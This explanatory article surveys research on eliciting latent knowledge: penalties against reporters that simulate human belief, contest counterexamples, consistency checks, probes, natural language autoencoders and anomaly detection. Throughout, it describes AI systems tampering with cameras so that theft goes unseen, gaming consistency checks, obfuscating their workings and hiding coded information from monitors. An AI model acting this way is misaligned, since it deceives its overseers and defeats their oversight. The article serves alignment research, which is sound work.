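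But sometimes it becomes clear what a person will believe before it becomes clear whether the diamond is safe. A reporter under this penalty does best to read the predictor's variables gradually and stop as soon as it has a good enough argument for an answer. An honest reporter would stop when it found an argument that the diamond is in the room. A faster one would also stop when it found an argument that the person will believe the diamond is in the room. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty rewards it. For example, a camera might freeze on a picture of the diamond during an uneventful night. The person's belief is settled when the camera freezes, but the diamond's safety depends on the rest of the night.

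A robber might first tamper with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the tampering happens, the theft is still undecided, but it is already clear that no one will believe the diamond is gone. The reporter stops computing at that point and answers that the diamond is safe. The vault's AI could produce the same sequence of events, since it searches for plans that get good answers.

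This bad reporter still does some direct translation but also uses a shortcut. If developers knew the shortcut, they could look for the translator that scores best with it, and then remove the shortcut. Developers usually won't know it, so Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization to find both the translator and the shortcut in a form that people can use. They estimate a less than 50 percent chance that the penalties can be improved enough to make typical bad reporters work this way.

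### Working with many different predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might determine whether there is a diamond by checking whether the 38th node equals the 187th, which would be meaningless in a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a penalty based on the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works with.

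Nobody can count those predictors directly. The proposed algorithm instead searches for the simplest alternative predictor with which the reporter's answers still look plausible to a person. Ignoring any remaining implausibility, the penalty is then:

complexity of the real predictor − complexity of the alternative + complexity of the reporter

Suppose the real predictor has a complexity of 1,000, the translator 300 and the simulator 200 (these figures are also invented). A complexity penalty alone would favour the simulator. But the translator needs an alternative predictor almost as complex as the real one, say 900, while the simulator needs one of only 100. The penalties are 1,000 − 900 + 300 = 400 for the translator and 1,000 − 100 + 200 = 1,100 for the simulator. The translator has the lower penalty because its parameters describe where the predictor represents diamonds, which is also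 a partial description of the predictor.

The breaker responds with a simulator that memorizes the real predictor, spot-checks the one it is given, and answers nonsense if they differ, so it now works with only one predictor. In the example above this doesn't help the simulator, because memorizing the predictor adds 1,000 to the reporter's complexity and brings the total penalty to 1,200. But a predictor can be enormous and still simple to describe. The Game of Life, for example, has three rules, however many cells there are. If the predictor's complexity is only 50, the translator's penalty can't fall below 300, while the penalty for the simulator with the check is 50 − 50 + 200 + 50 = 250.

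The formula also has a loophole when the predictor is complex. The simulator could store only the real predictor's complexity, a single number, and give nonsense answers whenever it is given a simpler predictor. If those answers are bad enough to rule out every simpler predictor, the simulator's penalty falls to about 200, half the translator's 400.

Two entrants in the 2022 contest suggested also penalizing any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that training could produce an obfuscated reporter, with workings so scrambled that removing the check would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

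### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

The comparison so far assumes that the simulator must include its own model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model instead. That would make a complexity penalty less effective against the simulator. If reuse cut the fixed part of the simulator's description in the Game of Life table from 8,000 bits to 800, the simulator would become the simpler reporter above 1,600 cells instead of 10,000.

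*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier attempt at the problem, which the 2021 report replaced, reaches a similar conclusion without placing any people inside the predictor. To answer well, a system needs a detailed model of the world and the human model in which people phrase their questions. Once it has both, connecting them through the observations takes very few extra bits. The essay's example is a wall of "still life", cells that never change. An adversary turns part of the wall into "soup", which changes but regulates itself to keep its cell counts the same. A system that connects its two models through the observations reports that the wall is intact.

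A predictor that has to describe people can't be as simple as three rules, which seems to undermine the counterexample to the many-predictors penalty. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this helps the builder, though they don't regard the question as completely settled. Both reporters fully describe how people answer questions, so both help equally with that part of the predictor, and the translator still has to make up for its extra complexity by helping with the rest.

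### Limiting what the reporter can read

Several contest entries let the reporter use only a limited number of the predictor's activations, the numbers its network computes for a given input. The hope was that this would leave enough information to translate but not enough to simulate a person.

If the reporter chooses which activations to read, the robber who steals only when undetected is again a counterexample, because the reporter may need fewer activations to predict what people will believe than to determine what is true. The same counterexample applies to entries that added a second model to reconstruct the video from the activations the reporter had read, and penalized the reporter when that model succeeded.

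Developers could instead assign each question a small, fixed set of activations. That might work for a predictor that simulates a grid and stores everything about one location together. But a predictor might keep a list of statements in an internal language, with each statement's position depending on the order in which the predictor added them. In that case, no such set would reliably contain the answer.

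The remaining option is to train many reporters, each on a random subset of the predictor's activations, and hope that some can translate but not simulate. But if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, almost every subset that is sufficient for translation may also be sufficient for simulation.

### Training reporters in sequence

Another group of entries proposed learning the translator in stages, rather than learning one for an alien predictor all at once. Developers would train a series of gradually stronger predictors, M₁ to M_N, with a reporter for each, and penalize only the change from one reporter to the next. If M₁ is simple enough, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. After that, a small update to the translator may always be easier than replacing it with a simulator.

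Suppose the first translator takes 400 bits, each update takes 500, and switching to a simulator takes 8,000. After 20 updates the translator has taken 10,400 bits in total, more than the simulator, but at every step updating took fewer bits than switching. The Alignment Research Center connects this proposal to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small changes.

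However, predictors may not improve smoothly in the way that matters. One that tracks gliders and other objects might begin to track individual cells as well, and average the two forecasts. Even if the new method has very little weight at first, an honest reporter needs a whole new translator for it. If that translator takes 9,000 bits to specify and a human simulator takes 8,000, adding the simulator is simpler. The likely result is a mixed reporter, which translates the knowledge stored in one form and simulates a person for the rest.

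A builder might hope for intermediate predictors that convert gliders into cells when a prediction requires more detail, since the reporter could learn from that conversion. The Center answers that in the hard cases, translating between gliders and cells is more complex than predicting with either. Using the same bits to improve the predictor's new method would then help prediction more, until the old method was no longer needed.

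### Using imperfect penalties together

Christiano and colleagues would still use these penalties if they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. All the reporters would do well on the training data, so one that reported tampering where a person would see nothing wrong would probably not be simulating a person. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with each other. The approach also requires at least one reporter to detect each problem, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it would almost certainly fail for models large enough to run their own learning or planning processes.

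## Can consistency checks or readings of the model's internals expose it?

The penalties on size and speed don't depend on whether a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. A person who compares the answers across many situations may notice a pattern that no single answer reveals. Suppose two almost identical plans both involve tampering, but it is visible on camera in only one. A human simulator reports tampering only in that one.

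Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing a reporter whose answers are implausible in aggregate. The predictor generates many futures, the reporter answers the same multiple-choice question about each, and a person judges how plausible the frequencies of the different answers are. The penalty is larger when the frequencies are less plausible.

### A suspicious correlation

Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Across ordinary plans, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the theft, and there is a 1 percent chance of tampering that makes it look as if nothing happened. Some plans have an odd property X, such as reading one memory location over and over. The predictor infers that this corrupts nearby memory and eventually the camera, so given X it assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering and a 1 percent chance to the vault stopping the theft. The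 person can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but doesn't see why it matters and still assigns 1 percent to each.

The diamond looks safe if either event happens. Given X, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50 percent to a safe-looking video, while the person assigns only 2 percent.

The human simulator takes its videos from the predictor and its reasoning from the person. When the diamond looks safe, the person considers tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations and gives each about 50 percent. Since half the videos look safe, the simulator reports about 25 percent for each event overall. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the person treats the events as independent, then

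P(both | looks safe) = (0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.005

Multiplying by the 50 percent of videos that look safe gives a joint probability of 0.25 percent. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 percent, which appears to be the figure for safe-looking videos alone. One of their footnotes multiplies by 50 percent to get the two 25 percent figures, and the joint probability needs the same step. The error doesn't affect the argument, because both 0.25 and 0.5 percent are far below the roughly 6 percent expected if the two events were independent.

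| Given X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, diamond stolen | 24.9% | 48.5% |
| Tampering, diamond safe | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| No tampering, diamond safe | 24.9% | 0.5% |
| No tampering, diamond stolen | 50% | 50.5% |

For the direct translator, the two events are independent, so the diamond has a 1 percent chance of being safe whether or not anyone tampered with the camera. For the human simulator, learning of tampering lowers that chance from 25 percent to 1 percent. In reality, the events might be somewhat anticorrelated, for instance if the vault has the resources for only one of them. The simulator would still show a stronger anticorrelation than the translator whenever the person underestimates how often the diamond will look safe.

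The person can use this without understanding X. They learn from the reporter's answers that safe-looking videos are more common given X than they expected, so they can infer which correlation a human simulator would produce.

### Gaming the check

A bad reporter can look for the same artifacts and remove them. It starts with the human simulator's probabilities and searches for a property of the current input that would make two other facts look suspiciously correlated. It then shifts the probabilities to offset that correlation, without changing what they imply about the video, and repeats this until the penalty is small enough. It could even end up looking more consistent than the direct translator, because the person's model contains errors that the honest answers don't accommodate. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this would be fatal to the approach.

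Cheating takes computation, and the builder might hope that it takes too much. To shift the probabilities in the right direction, the reporter has to compute which way the person is wrong about X. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several inputs, which takes a lot of computation when the predictor is huge. But an intermediate model, only slightly better than the person's, might reveal the same errors. In ARC's illustration, the person's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If computation is proportional to size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take two billionths as much computation as one run of the predictor.

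Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight". If the developers compare randomly chosen sets of inputs, a bad reporter has to answer each one without information about which other answers it must match. Similarly, in complexity theory, a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because the two must give consistent answers without seeing each other's questions. Some check of this kind might make honesty the easiest policy, but nobody has produced one. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that a consistent false story always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth.

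Sam Marks won a prize in the 2022 contest for another check across inputs, which would penalize a reporter for large changes in its answer when the predictor's state has hardly changed. In the example, a robber repeatedly raises a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second at first and half as long each time after that, until the tenth attempt falls between two frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center replies that small changes in the state can represent large changes in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning, so the penalty would fall on the direct translator instead.

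### Looking for truth in the activations

Researchers have tried a much smaller consistency check on real language models. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, looks for a linear probe (a weighted sum of the model's activations) that gives pairs of contradictory statements probabilities adding up to about one. A second term in the loss keeps the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The training uses no labels, so the probe has no human errors to copy.

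Other properties besides truth also reverse when a statement is negated. A probe that tracks what a typical person believes might give 0.95 to "the diamond is there" and 0.05 to "the diamond is not there", and it would pass the consistency check. The human simulator is consistent in the same way. The method also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so researchers normally use some labelled examples to decide.

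In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues measured how well such probes work when a model's output is wrong but its knowledge is intact. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 models. The fine-tuned models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

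In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested whether they recovered the correct answers on Bob's hardest quarter. They scored each probe by how much of the gap it closed between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best probe, a logistic regression trained with labels, closed 75 percent of the gap, or 89 percent when question difficulty did not change between training and testing. Contrast-consistent search closed 54 percent, but only 15 percent when it was trained without labels on the whole mixture of questions, as its inventors intended.

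The supervised result is some evidence against the pessimistic view. The labels on Alice's questions matched both the correct answer and the model's upcoming output, and probes on the middle layers mostly generalized as if they had learned to track the correct answer. But the alternative in this experiment was the model's own output, whereas the human simulator tracks a person's belief. These models also represented the truth simply enough for a weighted sum to find it, which might not be possible under ontology mismatch. Canavan and colleagues built less convenient datasets that are a closer test, and standard techniques proved unreliable on them.

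### Answers that help a second model

The largest family of prizewinning entries in 2022 proposed rewarding information instead of consistency. The human simulator can't distinguish worlds with the same video, so the idea was to reward a reporter whose answers vary more. This fails because the reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick some world that fits the video, which makes its answers vary a great deal without making them meaningful.

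The entrants therefore wanted the reporter's answers to vary in useful ways. They proposed rewarding the reporter when a second model can use its answers to guess the predictor's activations well. If the predictor has represented a theft, the answer "the diamond is gone" narrows down the predictor's state in a way that "the diamond is safe" does not. The plan looks most promising when the second model has limited computing power, because it then can't decode answers that the reporter has scrambled.

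A reporter can still hide a simple code in its wording. If it can express each answer in four ways, its choice of wording carries two extra bits, so a thousand answers carry 2,000 bits that no human reader would notice. It can also answer yes or no according to the code when people cannot check the answer.

Developers could strip out the wording and require all the answers to be consistent. In the Alignment Research Center's harder counterexample, the reporter puts the code in the world it describes. That world fits the video, and the reporter encodes information in details that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can easily exclude questions about the moon, but the video also leaves open whether anyone tampered with the camera. The Center awarded these entries prizes because it thought the counterexample required a substantial extra assumption,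 that a reporter could do this efficiently.

Abram Demski's winning entry checked the reporter by changing the predictor's state. Developers make the smallest change that flips one of the reporter's answers, recompute everything that follows, and ask a person whether the other answers still make sense. The Center's bad reporter monitors one fixed part of the state. When someone alters that part, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical situation and simulates a person reasoning about it.

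### Translating activations into text

Something very close to the second-model proposal now exists. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models at Anthropic. The verbalizer receives one activation vector h from a target model and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training minimizes the average of

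‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The finished systems account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

The verbalizer corresponds to the entrants' reporter and the reconstructor to their second model, although the verbalizer writes a description instead of answering questions. The reconstructor isn't especially limited either, since it is a copy of the target's layers up to the one under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. They keep it readable with a penalty and by training both models, before the main training, on Claude-written summaries of the text that produced each activation.

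That starting point is a little awkward here, because a summary of the preceding text is roughly what an onlooker would write. The verbalizer therefore begins as something like a simulator of a reader, and only the reconstruction stage moves it beyond that. Its texts also contain false details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually get the theme right, and that claims which recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Naming the wrong king may well help the reconstructor find roughly the right vector, in which case the free details are carrying information to it, as ARC predicted.

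There is good evidence that a verbalizer's descriptions contain more than someone could guess from reading the model's text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a verbalizer merely reconstructs the nearby text and comments on it. Four base models were each fine-tuned into three versions, which concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Verbalizers trained only on the original models named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, and they gave three different answers for three versions processing identical text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the concealed word from most of their models by verbalizing the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's.

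*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for facts that a model has picked up but does not report well, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was asked to identify these facts, with the question phrased in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, it did better when given text descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the document itself.

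This knowledge may not be the target's, because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and may draw conclusions that the target never drew. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which explanations reflected the verbalizer's processing instead of the target's. It also describes an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirmed that the loop from activation to text and back was working, and did not prove that the descriptions were good. Explanations that hid a code for the activation in their wording would also score well on this test.

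Interventions are harder to fake. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to describe a mouse, converted the original and edited explanations back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This avoids the Center's objection to Demski's entry, because editing a signal that only the reporter reads would not change what the target model writes.

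The evidence is indirect for beliefs that nobody can observe. The method detects a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after researchers make the tests more realistic, as one would expect if it worked. But the secret words and native languages are things people already have names for. None of these experiments involves ontology mismatch, or a model that has found a way to fool its evaluators they could not have conceived of.

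Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, as of December 2026, Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says the need for the tools is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

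### The reason the answers agree

Christiano and colleagues had anticipated the difficulty with reading a model's internals. When a human concept is a very complicated function of the activations, the structure researchers hope to find can come from their interpretation rather than from the model, and they still need a way to choose between interpretations. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent.

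People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor has a structure linking the two facts, perhaps two neurons with a large weight between them. The human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find coherent. Training could look for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, meaning a way to verify it without running the whole system on many inputs.

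The simplest version would favour reporters with shorter reasons. A more ambitious version treats the reason as evidence that the reporter has correctly matched the person's concepts to the predictor's. If the prior odds of a correct match are one in a million (an invented figure), the developers would need a reason more than a million times more likely under a correct match than under a random reporter. If they found that the human simulator searches for coherent stories, that would explain its consistency and leave little evidence of a correct match. Christiano and colleagues admitted that all this was vague and that they had no good account of what a reason is.

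In 2022 Christiano proposed looking for anomalies in how a network arrives at its output, which requires less than a full translation. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version on the quirky models. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to those responses, and flagged questions whose responses fell far from it. Given one of Bob's hard questions and one of Alice's, the detector scored Bob's as more anomalous about 95 percent of the time, even though it was fitted without any examples of Bob's errors. Such a detector can't locate the diamond, but it could detect that the predictor is forecasting a picture of a diamond for an unusual reason, and the owner could reject the plan on that basis alone.
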